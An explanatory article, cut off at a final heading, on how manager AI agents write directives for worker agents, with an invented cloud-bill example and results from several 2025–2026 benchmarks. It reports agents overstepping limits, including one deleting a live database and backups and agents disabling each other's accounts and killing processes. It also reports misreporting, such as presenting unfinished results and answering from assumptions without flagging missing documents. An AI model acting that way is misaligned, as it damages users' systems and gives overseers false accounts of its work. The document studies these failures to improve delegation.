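# How managing AI agents delegate to worker agents: misread directives, partial execution and the principal-agent problem

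## How one AI agent gives work to others

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses each action and ordinary software carries it out. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as to open a file or search the web, which developers call a tool call. The software executes the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as models using tools in a loop. The loop runs until the model judges the job finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

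A model can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which has a maximum length. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a window of 1.05 million tokens, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 estimates at about 1,500 A4 pages in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra现已登陆ChatGPT Work、Codex及API* (2026). An agent fills the window quickly because everything goes into it, including the instructions, the conversation, each file it opens and each error message. The quality of its work can also drop well before the window is full. OpenAI's documentation distinguishes context pollution, where noisy intermediate output buries the useful information, from context rot, a gradual decline as less relevant detail accumulates.

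Many systems divide a job among several agents. The manager, also called the orchestrator, lead agent or main agent, splits the job, instructs the other agents and combines their results. An agent that receives an instruction is a worker, or subagent. The instruction is called a directive, and it states the goal but leaves at least some of the method to the worker. A handoff is any transfer of a task or result from one agent to another, usually as written text.

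By the end of 2026, delegation between agents is an ordinary feature of commercial products. *MS-EVAL* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for delegation, lists Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as examples, and OpenAI's own documentation adds ChatGPT Work. Willison (2026) noted in March that support was already widespread among coding agents. The products differ in how readily they delegate. ChatGPT Work mostly delegates when the user asks, but on its Ultra setting it can start workers unprompted. Claude decides for itself when to delegate. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Opus 5 delegates so much more readily than earlier models that Claude Code's standard instructions now tell it not to start workers unless someone asks. The same documentation recommends delegation for a few tasks at a time, though *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with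 Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents.

### Why an agent hands work over, and what it costs

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, describes three situations in which several agents consistently do better than one. The first is when a subtask would clutter an agent's context window with irrelevant information. For example, a customer-support agent diagnosing a technical fault may need to look up an order. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of past purchases and shipping details to its window, where they stay for the rest of the diagnosis. A worker agent can instead read the order history in its own window and send back the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

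Independent parts of a job can also run at the same time. When Anthropic's research team asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, a single agent failed after a slow, step-by-step search, while a manager that divided the search among workers found the answers. The gain in speed is less certain. The team reports cutting research time by up to 90% on complex queries, partly by running three to five workers at once, but it compared the system with its own earlier agents, which searched in sequence. The later guide says that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent because they do much more computing, and that their main benefit is thoroughness.

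An agent with 20 or more tools starts to pick the wrong one. In the guide's example, a company connects an agent to its customer records, marketing software and messaging platform, which together have over 40 tools, and the agent confuses similar operations on different platforms. Three specialists, each with a short list of tools, avoid most of this confusion, provided the manager sends each request to the right specialist. A short list is also safer, because a worker that can read files but has no tool for changing them can't damage them.

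Anthropic thinks that outside these situations, the overhead of coordination usually outweighs its benefits. It was still giving similar advice in October 2026, in *Building agents*, which discusses when to merge workers back into the main agent.

Delegation uses more tokens, which model providers bill for. In Anthropic's testing, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because every agent needs its own copy of the background, the agents send each other messages, and each handoff requires a summary. The company's 2025 research system falls within that range. It used about 15 times the tokens of an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times, so the multi-agent system used a little under four times as many tokens as the single agent. IT之家 gives GPT-6 Astra's price as $10 per million input tokens. At that price, a job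 that takes one agent a million input tokens would go from $10 to between $30 and $100, if Anthropic's multiple carries over to another company's model. Ding and colleagues measured the difference directly and found extra costs of up to $4.20 per task, though costs fell for one of the eight models.

### A worker as four choices

In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe any agent as four choices, written Φ = (I, C, T, M), which a manager makes when it starts a worker. Two of them determine what the worker knows about the job: the instruction (I), which gives the current objective and the success criteria, and the context (C), which is the background the manager selects for this piece of work. The other two, the set of tools (T) and the model that does the thinking (M), determine what the worker can do.

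The manager makes these four choices again for each subtask. It has only two actions: Delegate(Φ), which starts a worker, and Finish(y), which ends the job with the answer y. Because it can't open files or run commands itself, everything it learns about the world after the user's request comes from what workers send back. Most commercial managers can also look at things themselves, but the more they delegate, the more they depend on workers' reports.

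The design also makes the trade-off between quality and cost explicit. The manager should maximise the expected value of

1{success} − λ · cost

where the first term is 1 if the job succeeds and 0 if it fails, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. With λ at zero the manager has no reason to economise on anything. As λ rises, a cheaper model for an easy subtask begins to pay, and so does starting fewer workers.

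A worker that fits this description is semi-autonomous, with more freedom than a fixed program but less standing than an equal partner. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) separates agents from workflows, in which developers fix the sequence of steps in advance. A script that deletes every database idle for 90 days will delete exactly those, including the one the company needs once a year for its tax return. A worker told to remove waste has to decide what counts as waste, where to look and when to stop. It might recognise that the tax database is needed but wrongly decide that something else is waste, and a second run from the same starting point could take different steps.

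Reid and colleagues describe swarms, in which agents work as equal partners who share the overall goal, communicate in every direction and divide the work among themselves without a central coordinator. A worker under a manager gets one part of the job, usually without seeing the whole, and has no say in how the work is divided. In Claude Code, a worker treats messages from the agent that started it as normal direction, including changes of course, but no message from another agent counts as the user's approval for an action that needs permission. Economists call the party who wants work done the principal and the party who does it the agent. A worker in Claude Code can be both, because it may start and manage workers of its own.

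### One cycle of delegation, on a cloud bill

In an invented example, a company pays a cloud provider $100,000 a month to run its databases and servers. The head of finance tells an agent to cut the bill by 20% without affecting customers. The agent acts as manager and plans to use three workers: one for databases, one for servers and one for the contracts with the provider, where a commitment of several years can earn a discount. The job can go wrong at four points: the wording of a directive, the worker's reading of it, the execution and the report.

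The manager begins by splitting the job. At this point it has the broadest view that any agent in the system will have. Its context window contains the finance head's request, the surrounding conversation, any documents it has opened, and a short description of each type of worker it can start. But it lacks details such as which databases sit idle and which of the three areas has the most waste, so the split is partly a guess. In this case the split also hides a dependency, because the right contract depends on how many servers the company will still run afterwards.

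Next the manager writes the directives. For databases it might write, "Find savings of 20% in our database costs and put them into effect." The directive is clear but leaves out the condition about customers. Because of this fault in the wording, a worker could follow it perfectly and still do harm. The manager can easily miss the omission because the condition is still in its own context window.

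A tool call then starts the worker. In Claude's developer kit, the text of that call is the only content that the manager passes down. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the worker's window also holds its standing instructions and, for most types of worker, the project's file of general notes and a snapshot of the state of its code. But the worker doesn't see the conversation or the files that the manager has already read. If the finance head mentioned earlier that the company's largest customer runs its reports at night, the databases worker will know this only if the manager included it in the call or it appears in the project's notes. The worker can't ask the user either, because Claude Code withholds the tool for doing so from workers. Only a fork starts with a copy of the manager's entire conversation. It needs no briefing, but its window is already partly full when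 it starts.

Now suppose the manager did remember to write "without affecting customers". The worker takes this to mean "cause no outages" and moves customer records to cheaper, slower storage. Every page of the company's website now takes two seconds longer to load, which the manager would certainly have counted as an effect. Here the worker has misread the instruction in good faith, and nothing in its context window reveals the mistake.

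The manager sees almost none of the query results and errors that a worker sees, because these intermediate steps stay in the worker's context window. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, the manager waited for each batch of workers to finish and could not steer them. Claude Code now runs workers in the background by default, and the manager can send a correction while they work, but it has little to base one on until a report arrives. Before a fix in 2026, Claude sometimes gave the user results from a background worker that had not finished.

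Execution fails when the databases worker understands the directive but examines only nine of the company's fourteen databases. Claude Code labels the output as partial if the worker reached its turn limit, so the manager can tell that the run is unfinished. The output gets no such label if the worker stopped because it considered the job done.

The worker reports back in text. In Ruan and colleagues' design, the report typically contains a short summary of the result, any relevant files, and error messages if something failed. In Claude Code, the manager gets the worker's final message. "Saved $8,000 a month with no effect on customers" could rest on a week of measurements or on an assumption, and the manager can't tell which from the sentence. Automatic checks at this stage are fairly crude. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes an experimental Codex mode for large batches that records an error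 for any worker that exits without reporting, but this doesn't catch reports that are wrong.

Once the worker's report is in its context window, the manager can accept the result, combine it with other workers' results, or have the work repeated. To have it repeated, the manager can resume the same worker, which keeps its full history, including its mistakes, or start a new one, whose only information about the first attempt is what the new directive includes.

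Combining the results is the only step at which all three reports can be compared. The databases worker reports savings of $8,000 a month, the servers worker $9,000 and the contracts worker $5,000. The total is $22,000, comfortably over the target. But the contracts worker calculated its discount on servers that the servers worker has since switched off, so part of the $5,000 won't be saved. Neither worker saw the other's work. The manager could catch the overlap if both reports listed the servers by name. If they give only totals, the manager will add them up, and the finance head, who reads a summary of the workers' summaries, will be given an inflated estimate that the bill will fall by 22%.

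## What a directive has to say

The missing condition in the cloud-bill example is easy to put back once someone notices it. Other gaps are harder to close, because a manager can't write down everything it knows or foresee everything the worker will run into.

Managers mostly leave out things that seem too obvious to mention. *AI Assisted Work*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an executive who asks an AI agent to read five quarterly earnings reports and suggest a strategy that addresses any shortfalls. Whether a possible cash shortage counts as a shortfall depends on the executive's attitude to risk, which the reports probably don't record. The agent will still return a memo that looks thorough. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, links such omissions to differences in experience. Senior people misjudge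 what their juniors know and so give them underspecified requests, and a capable manager agent could make the same mistake with a weaker worker.

A directive also can't provide for every case, a problem economists know from contracts. A rule fixed in advance may not suit what the worker finds. Claude Code's standard instructions used to tell the model to avoid comments in code by default. Martin (2026) points out in *Unhobbling agent harnesses* that this can be wrong for a project whose programmers document everything in detail. Anthropic replaced the rule with an instruction to match the surrounding code, which the model can apply to projects that nobody at Anthropic has seen.

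A short directive leaves the worker to guess. A longer one takes effort to write but costs little to read, since 250 tokens cost a quarter of a cent at GPT-6 Astra's price. Unnecessary instructions cost more through the extra work they create. In a test that Martin describes, on a small customer-support benchmark of 44 tickets, adding an instruction to look up the order again after any refund or escalation raised Claude Opus 5.5's cost per ticket by about 23%, from 1.59 to 1.95 cents, with no gain in performance. Anthropic has also removed over 80% of Claude Code's standard instructions for its newer models, including many fixed rules, without a measurable loss on its coding evaluations. In July 2026, Willison passed on similar advice, which was to tell Claude Fable to use its own judgement about which changes need tests instead of specifying them.

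These results are a good reason to cut rules about method, but not to cut facts the worker has no other way to learn. A directive can be long because it contains many such facts.

### The elements of a directive

While building its 2025 research system, Anthropic concluded that each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. At first it had let the manager give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". Three workers each read that instruction reasonably, but one explored the 2021 shortage of car chips while the other two duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains.

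In the semiconductor case, an objective that named the year would have kept the first worker from researching 2021, and task boundaries would have kept the other two from overlapping. Guidance on sources matters because an agent cannot find something on the web if it exists only in a company's Slack messages. Specifying the output format mostly helps the manager, which has to combine the results.

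Agents were also bad at judging how much effort a job deserved, and early versions of the manager started 50 workers for simple queries. Anthropic therefore wrote rules into the manager's instructions:

- simple fact-finding: one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls
- a direct comparison: 2 to 4 workers making 10 to 15 calls each
- complex research: more than 10 workers with clearly divided responsibilities

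The numbers suited the models of 2025, but newer models can still start more workers than a task needs, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section for developers with this problem. Developers can now also choose an effort level, which affects how much the model thinks and how many tool calls it makes. Anthropic recommends the lowest level for well-specified tasks, so a careful directive can make the worker cheaper to run.

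Newer guides also recommend giving the reason for the request. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests a template that states the larger task, who it is for and what the result will enable them to do, because the model tends to perform better when it doesn't have to infer the intent. It also recommends explicit limits on action, since Fable 5 occasionally takes unrequested actions, such as drafting an email. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, telling the model to report side issues without fixing them substantially reduced unrequested additions, with no measurable change in task success.

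A UT Austin lecture on delegation asks students to explain why a role label such as "reviewer" is not enough to define a useful delegation. Students have to choose the evidence each worker receives, the form of the handoff, an acceptance check, a budget and a stopping rule. The acceptance check is a useful addition to Anthropic's list because it makes the manager decide what a good result looks like before seeing one.

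### Which choices to leave open

*AI Assisted Work* calls a prompt sufficient if the agent can complete the work without making an arbitrary choice. "Design an appealing dashboard" is insufficient because only the person asking knows what appeals to them. Adding "thoroughly" or "make no mistakes" doesn't help, since neither gives the agent any information about the task. The writer can test a prompt by imagining an expert in the subject who has only the prompt, and looking for anything that expert would have to guess.

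Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends showing a prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, because if the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too. A manager agent could similarly give its draft directive to a fresh agent and ask which decisions that agent would have to guess. This would catch some omissions the manager overlooks.

A sufficient prompt can still be a bad one. The essay treats "build a login screen using the brand kit I provided earlier" as insufficient, but treats the same request as sufficient once it asks for a visual design matching the most popular app on the App Store. The worker then has much less to guess, but the most popular app that week might be a children's game, whose design could be wrong for the product.

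Sufficiency is also too strict a standard if it means that a directive must settle every choice. The worker should decide anything it can settle by looking, such as which servers are idle, because it will have usage records that the manager has never opened. It can also make choices whose outcome doesn't matter, such as the order in which it examines the servers. The manager needs to settle choices that depend on what someone wants and would be harmful to get wrong. For example, the manager should specify how much slower a customer's page may load, because the worker can't determine that from data about the servers.

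The essay presents a more pessimistic view of agents than this. It contrasts them with Lieutenant Rowan, the hero of an 1899 essay, who took a letter from the US president to General Garcia in Cuba without asking where Garcia was. It argues that people fill such gaps unprompted and AI agents don't. That underrates current agents when the missing context is written down somewhere, as with Claude Code's instruction to match the surrounding code. The argument is much stronger for context that exists only in someone's head.

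### Orders that state the purpose

Military commanders have long had to instruct people they couldn't supervise. One solution, mission command, goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO now uses it as its overarching command philosophy. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an arrangement in which the leader states an intent, sets the acceptable level of risk and defines the outcome, while subordinates make the local decisions. Australian doctrine defines the commander's intent as a clear and concise expression of the operation's "purpose, method and end state". The method is only an outline, because the orders follow the principle of "what not how".

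For the servers worker, the purpose is a lower cloud bill, the method is to remove idle and oversized servers, and the end state is a company that pays less while its customers notice nothing. Suppose the worker finds a cheap server that copies huge amounts of data into expensive storage every night. A directive to remove idle and oversized servers doesn't cover this case, but a worker that knows the purpose has a reason to report it.

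Mission command requires subordinates who are competent, share an understanding of the situation with the commander, and have the discipline to use their initiative within the commander's intent. It also requires mutual trust, which grows out of shared experience and proven reliability. Hepworth and colleagues reproduce ratings from 2020 of how far machines can meet the principles of mission command. The ratings are "yes" for competence and accepting risk, "no" for mutual trust, and "yes and no" for shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative.

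Those ratings predate today's language-model agents, and some of the mixed answers would probably be more favourable now. A manager and worker that run on the same model have more shared training than any two officers, which may help them interpret a phrase the same way. But the worker usually hasn't seen the manager's conversation, so it lacks the manager's knowledge of the situation.

Hepworth and colleagues point out that a commander may come to trust how a machine behaves, but the machine doesn't trust the commander in return. Mission command also needs subordinates who will speak up about a bad order. Tomašev and colleagues warn that worker agents may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request, partly because models tend to be sycophantic. Current systems comply with anything that doesn't trigger a hard safety rule, so they carry out requests that are harmless in general but wrong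 for the situation. A manager agent can copy the form of a mission order, but it should therefore write out the limits that an officer might leave to shared training.

### What happens when information is missing

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured which omissions do the most damage. The researchers adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a report from access logs, and wrote complete instructions for each. They also wrote six other versions of each set of instructions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each running in four agent programs, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the original task and kept to the original constraints, including any removed from the instructions.

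| Instructions | Completed the task | Kept the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When a directive omits the goal, the manager will probably find out, because the work usually doesn't get done. In the experiment, some runs with a missing goal ended with the agent asking a question, which went unanswered. Agents given ambiguous context used 181,100 tokens on average, compared with 106,900 for those given complete instructions, perhaps because they had to find and compare possible sources of data.

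Missing constraints are more dangerous, because the agents finished as often as before but every finished job broke a rule. This result needs careful reading, because the researchers had deliberately supplied tools that broke the constraints and then removed the statements that ruled them out. When the instructions stated the constraints, the agents kept them in 98.7% of runs. Stating limits is an excellent use of a manager's tokens, since these agents were good at following them but very bad at inferring them.

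How well a model carried out complete instructions was also a poor predictor of how well it handled incomplete ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models with complete instructions, but ranked fourth and fifth on average across the incomplete versions.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested work much closer to the servers worker's. They built 69 routine tasks in software operations, such as restarting a test deployment or deleting an expired file, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. The system and the correct action stayed the same. An automatic check compared the system before and after each run.

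Across five combinations of model and agent program, agents changed the wrong object, went further than necessary, or both in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. They changed the wrong object mainly because the target was vague, such as "the old one" when that fitted several objects. They were barely less willing to act when the wording placed the task on a shared or live system, where a mistake would spread.

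Those rates are closer to what a careless manager should expect from workers it doesn't supervise than to what happens in ordinary use, because only one wording in 32 was fully explicit and the agents ran with permission prompts switched off. Ji and colleagues also cite a reported accident at the company PocketOS in 2026. An agent working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, deleted the company's live database and backups. Nothing in its instruction had confined it to the staging environment.

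### When a question costs less than a guess

A worker that notices a gap can ask. Let p be the probability that its best guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and q the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

p × L > q

Suppose the worker thinks there is a 5% chance that a customer depends on a server that looks idle, and that an outage would cost $10,000. The expected loss from guessing is $500, which far outweighs the tokens and delay of asking. The worker might have a 50% chance of guessing the name of a results file wrong, but a wrong name would do almost no harm, so the worker should just pick one. The potential loss is largest for actions that nobody can undo. Tomašev and colleagues contrast deleting a database with flagging an entry in it, and sending an email with drafting one.

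The answer also has to be able to change what the worker does. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when it expects the question to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve how it then uses tools. If the worker would leave the server running whatever the answer, it has no reason to ask.

Asking too often also causes problems. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic introduced a more automatic mode partly because people were tiring of them. Someone who approves nearly everything may not be reading closely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to raise a problem when they should.

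Anthropic suggests instructions for Claude Fable 5.1 that fit the inequality fairly well. The model should make routine decisions itself and check in only when different readings would lead to materially different work. If a question comes up partway through, it should first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer, then state its assumption and continue. If a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless, it should instead ask, and hand over its progress along with the question. A worker that can't reach the user can still follow these instructions by putting the question in its report, and the manager then resumes it with an answer. Anthropic warns that a companion instruction to work autonomously can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

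Huang and colleagues estimated how often the agents would have succeeded if their questions had been answered. For each run in which an agent asked for information, they substituted that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. The estimate is generous because it assumes that every question gets a full answer. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, and from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. The 3.2% figure implies that the agents asked in only about 4% or 5% of the runs with missing constraints.

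The software around the model strongly affected how often agents asked questions. Averaged over the incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with one agent program, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. But even an agent that asks readily can only ask about doubts it has. A worker will notice a missing goal when it tries to do the work, but a missing prohibition gives it nothing to be unsure about, so its estimate of p is close to zero and it goes ahead. The manager therefore can't rely on questions to fill in the constraints.

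### A directive for the servers worker

"Cut our server costs by 20% without affecting customers" would be a poor directive for the servers worker. It includes a goal and a constraint, which is more than the databases worker got at first, but a better directive takes about 160 words.

| Sentence in the better directive | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| "The company wants its $100,000 monthly cloud bill to fall by 20% without customers noticing, and your part is the servers." | The worker lowers the server bill by moving load to the databases, and the total stays the same. |
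| "Aim for a 20% saving, but report a smaller one if reaching 20% would break a condition below." | The worker switches off something useful to reach the number. |
| "Customers must see no outages, and no page may load more than 0.1 seconds slower." | The worker thinks only of outages, as the databases worker did. |
| "Use at least five weeks of usage records, including nights, because our largest customer runs its reports at night." | The worker samples a few working days and mistakes a reporting server for an idle one. |
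| "Work only on the 40 servers listed below. Other workers have the databases and the contracts." | The worker changes a server with a similar name, or does another worker's job. |
| "You may shrink servers or switch them off, but do not delete any server or its disks." | A wrong guess becomes permanent. |
| "If you can't tell who uses a server, leave it running, finish the rest and put the question in your report." | The worker guesses, or holds up the whole job while it waits for an answer. |
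| "For each server, return its name, the change, the monthly saving and the measurements behind it, and list any server you did not examine." | The manager counts a discount on a server that is now off, or takes a partial check for a full one. |

The worker still decides where to start, how to measure load, and whether to shrink a server or switch it off. The sentence about five weeks of records is most open to Martin's objection, since a capable worker might choose a sensible period by itself. The manager could drop the number of weeks and keep the fact about the customer, which also alerts the worker to other jobs that run at odd hours.

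The manager doesn't know the limit of 0.1 seconds either, because the finance head said only "without affecting customers". To state the limit in the directive, the manager has to ask the finance head what the phrase means. Asking before three workers have each acted on their own interpretation wastes much less work than asking afterward.

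## How directives are misread, and how errors add up along a chain

Even after the manager has correctly interpreted the finance head's request, it can lose part of the meaning or add something false when it writes directives for the three workers. A worker can also misread an accurate directive. If that worker starts workers of its own, the same errors can happen again one level down.

### How a directive loses its meaning

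A manager that summarises can leave out details it had in its context window. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked language models to build AI agents for businesses. In the researchers' own agent program, a manager interviewed a simulated customer, and a coding worker saw only the manager's written instructions. In 29 of 292 builds, the exact names of the input and output fields didn't reach the worker. That is enough to break a program, because software that looks for "invoice_number" won't find a field called "invoice_no". Weaker models, which struggle with long contexts, lost more, and the strongest models avoided the problem. Other requirements never reached the manager, because the simulated customers gave details only when asked. Even Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, drew out only 65% of the requirements.

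The simplest way to avoid losing details is to pass along the original text. If the manager copies the customer's list of fields into the directive, or tells the worker which file contains it, the worker can see every field even if the manager's summary omits one.

The same fix works when a whole set of the manager's constraints doesn't reach the worker. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) describes starting Claude Code with "skills", which are files of guidance for particular kinds of work, and assuming that workers would follow them too. They didn't, because workers don't inherit the manager's active skills. Garg considered approving every worker in advance but decided that this would soon become a ritual. The manager now names the skills that matter for each task and points the worker to the files.

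A manager can also add false information to its instructions. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave agents lists of book titles and asked for the release years, without saying that the titles were books. Some of the books, including Abby Jimenez's novel *The Night We Met*, came out in 2026, after the models' training data ended. A manager running on GPT-5 told its worker to find the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The worker correctly answered 2015, but the user needed the novel's release year, 2026.

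GPT-5 could safely fill in such details from memory for older books. When it had to delegate and added what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for the 2026 ones. For older books, its overall accuracy was 95% when it searched alone and 93% when it had to delegate. For the 2026 books, it was 91% and 60%. False additions don't explain the whole gap, since workers also failed to tell the manager when they couldn't open a page. But a manager should mark its guesses as guesses, especially about anything recent.

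Workers can make this worse by taking the words literally. For *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, the manager asked a worker for the year of the most notable "film or short film" with that title. The novel appeared three times in the worker's search results, but the worker guessed 1913 for a film, and the manager gave that year to the user. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) uses the more ordinary example of "buy me new shoes", where any sensible person would assume that size and price also matter.

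One remedy is for the worker to restate the task before it starts. The databases worker might have written, "I will lower database costs without causing outages," and the manager could have replied that slow pages count too. This takes one extra exchange and only works if the manager compares the restatement with what it wants. It also can't correct a mistake that the manager shares. A manager that thinks *The Calamity Club* is a film will approve a plan to look for a film.

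When a directive leaves a gap, the worker may fill it with its own default. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles in a software company, for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word. ChatDev wrote a game with a small fixed list of words. The request had left the source of the words open, but ChatDev still used a fixed list when the researchers explicitly asked for no fixed word bank and a new random word each day. A manager that sees only the finished game can't tell whether its directive was vague or the worker ignored it, and rewriting the directive helps only if it was vague.

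Finally, two workers can each make a sensible assumption that conflicts with the other's. In Garg's session, four workers were changing the same project when one ran "git stash", a command that sets aside all the uncommitted changes in a folder. That is harmless for a programmer working alone, but here it could have set aside the other workers' unfinished changes too. Nothing broke, but Garg banned such commands for workers running at the same time. The contracts worker in the cloud example made a similar mistake when it assumed the number of servers would stay the same.

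A shared written plan can make these conflicts visible. For the cloud bill, it could be a table of the 40 servers where the servers worker records each change and the contracts worker gets the figures for its discount. But a shared place to write isn't enough to prevent conflicts. Anthropic gave groups of agents a shared forum and code repository and 12 hours to build a game. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes, many of which conflicted, and then abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 agents avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files.

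The results can be much worse without any plan. Anthropic also told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents quickly assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them, and began disabling each other's accounts and killing each other's processes. If each directive had mentioned the other two agents, they would probably have seen that their instructions conflicted.

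### What the records of failed runs show

Cemri and colleagues produced the best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems. They collected traces (full records) of more than 200 runs from seven systems, averaging over 15,000 lines each. Expert annotators read more than 150 of the traces without preset categories, noted what went wrong and grouped the notes into types of failure.

Three annotators then labelled five traces separately to test their agreement. At first, their Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After rewriting the definitions, they scored 0.92 and 0.84 on two fresh sets of traces. OpenAI's o1 model, which had a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels, labelled the rest. The final list has 14 types of failure in three categories. A version from October 2025 extends the labels to 1,642 traces, and the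 shares change only slightly.

| Category | Examples | Share, April 2025 | Share, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification or system design | Ignoring a requirement, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Assuming instead of asking, drifting off the task, withholding information | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Verification | Stopping early, checking too little or wrongly | 21.3% | 23.5% |

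These are shares of the labelled failures, so they don't show how often a run fails. They also don't measure misreading directly. In the April figures, the closest types are ignoring the task's requirements (11.0%), proceeding on an assumption instead of asking (11.7%), losing earlier conversation (3.3%) and withholding information (1.7%). Together they make up a little over a quarter of the failures. That is only a rough estimate of misreading, because an agent can ignore a requirement it understood.

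One of the traces shows how two of these types combine. A supervisor agent told a worker to log in to a phone app with an email address as the username. The worker opened the app's documentation, which stated that the username was a phone number, but tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, the worker reported that the credentials were wrong and asked for the right ones. It didn't mention that the app required a phone number, the supervisor didn't ask about the format, and the attempts kept failing.

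The traces come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now very old. Cemri and colleagues expected better models not to be enough, because many of the failures came from how the systems were organised. As evidence, they showed that improving ChatDev's role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4% with the same model and user request. This shows that organisation matters, but it doesn't show that these failures will persist in better models. The loss of field names may not, since the strongest models of 2026 no longer make that mistake.

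Researchers still use the list. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (April 2026) applies it to systems running on newer open models such as GPT-oss-20B. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared three forecasting failures with it and found that one, in which agents settled on a midpoint, didn't fit any single type.

In a larger revision from October 2026, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private documents and worked for a different person or organisation. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One of their 20 types of failure, scope distortion, closely matches the lost constraints described above. When an agent passed on part of a job, it often dropped, narrowed or broadened a limit such as a maximum price or a required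 approval. In another type, an agent asked another agent to analyse a document that only the first agent had. Some agents replied that they didn't have the document, while others answered from assumptions without mentioning that it was missing.

The study also offers some support for restating. Agents whose records had to match sometimes filed contradictory ones, while agents that succeeded had confirmed the terms with each other "line by line" before filing. More careful agents might have succeeded anyway, so this doesn't prove that confirming the terms caused the success.

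### How a requirement turns into a remark

A constraint can remain in the text but no longer have its intended effect. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented office tasks, such as sending a summary to an outside company before a deadline when the required security approval is missing. A reviewer saw the full record and correctly identified the missing approval as a reason to stop. A separate step produced a handoff, and an executor then chose an action based on the handoff, without seeing the full policy.

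When the handoff passed on the reviewer's finding directly, no executor took a forbidden action. The researchers then had the handoff leave the approval to someone later in the chain. In 76.7% of those runs, the handoff no longer made the action depend on the approval, and in 60.8% the executor took the forbidden action. One handoff described the approval as a formality that shouldn't delay the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

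These rates are far higher than a manager should expect in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues designed the conditions to put pressure on the constraint, and they told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for caveats alone. Models also differed a lot. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4 mini never took a forbidden action, while another model did so in an average of 58.3% of runs.

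The study's results on repairing handoffs are more useful than its error rates. The researchers took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each through two executors. Without repair, the executors took the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when the researchers restored four items: the instruction to stop, the missing condition, who can satisfy it and what to do in the meantime. Telling the executor to check for authorisation lowered the rate to 1.6%, but left the handoff unrepaired for the next agent.

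A manager can fit all four items into a short directive. A worker may read "The three-year contract still needs approval" as a remark rather than an instruction. A better version is "Do not sign the three-year contract until the head of finance approves it. Until then, send only the quote."

### The chain formula

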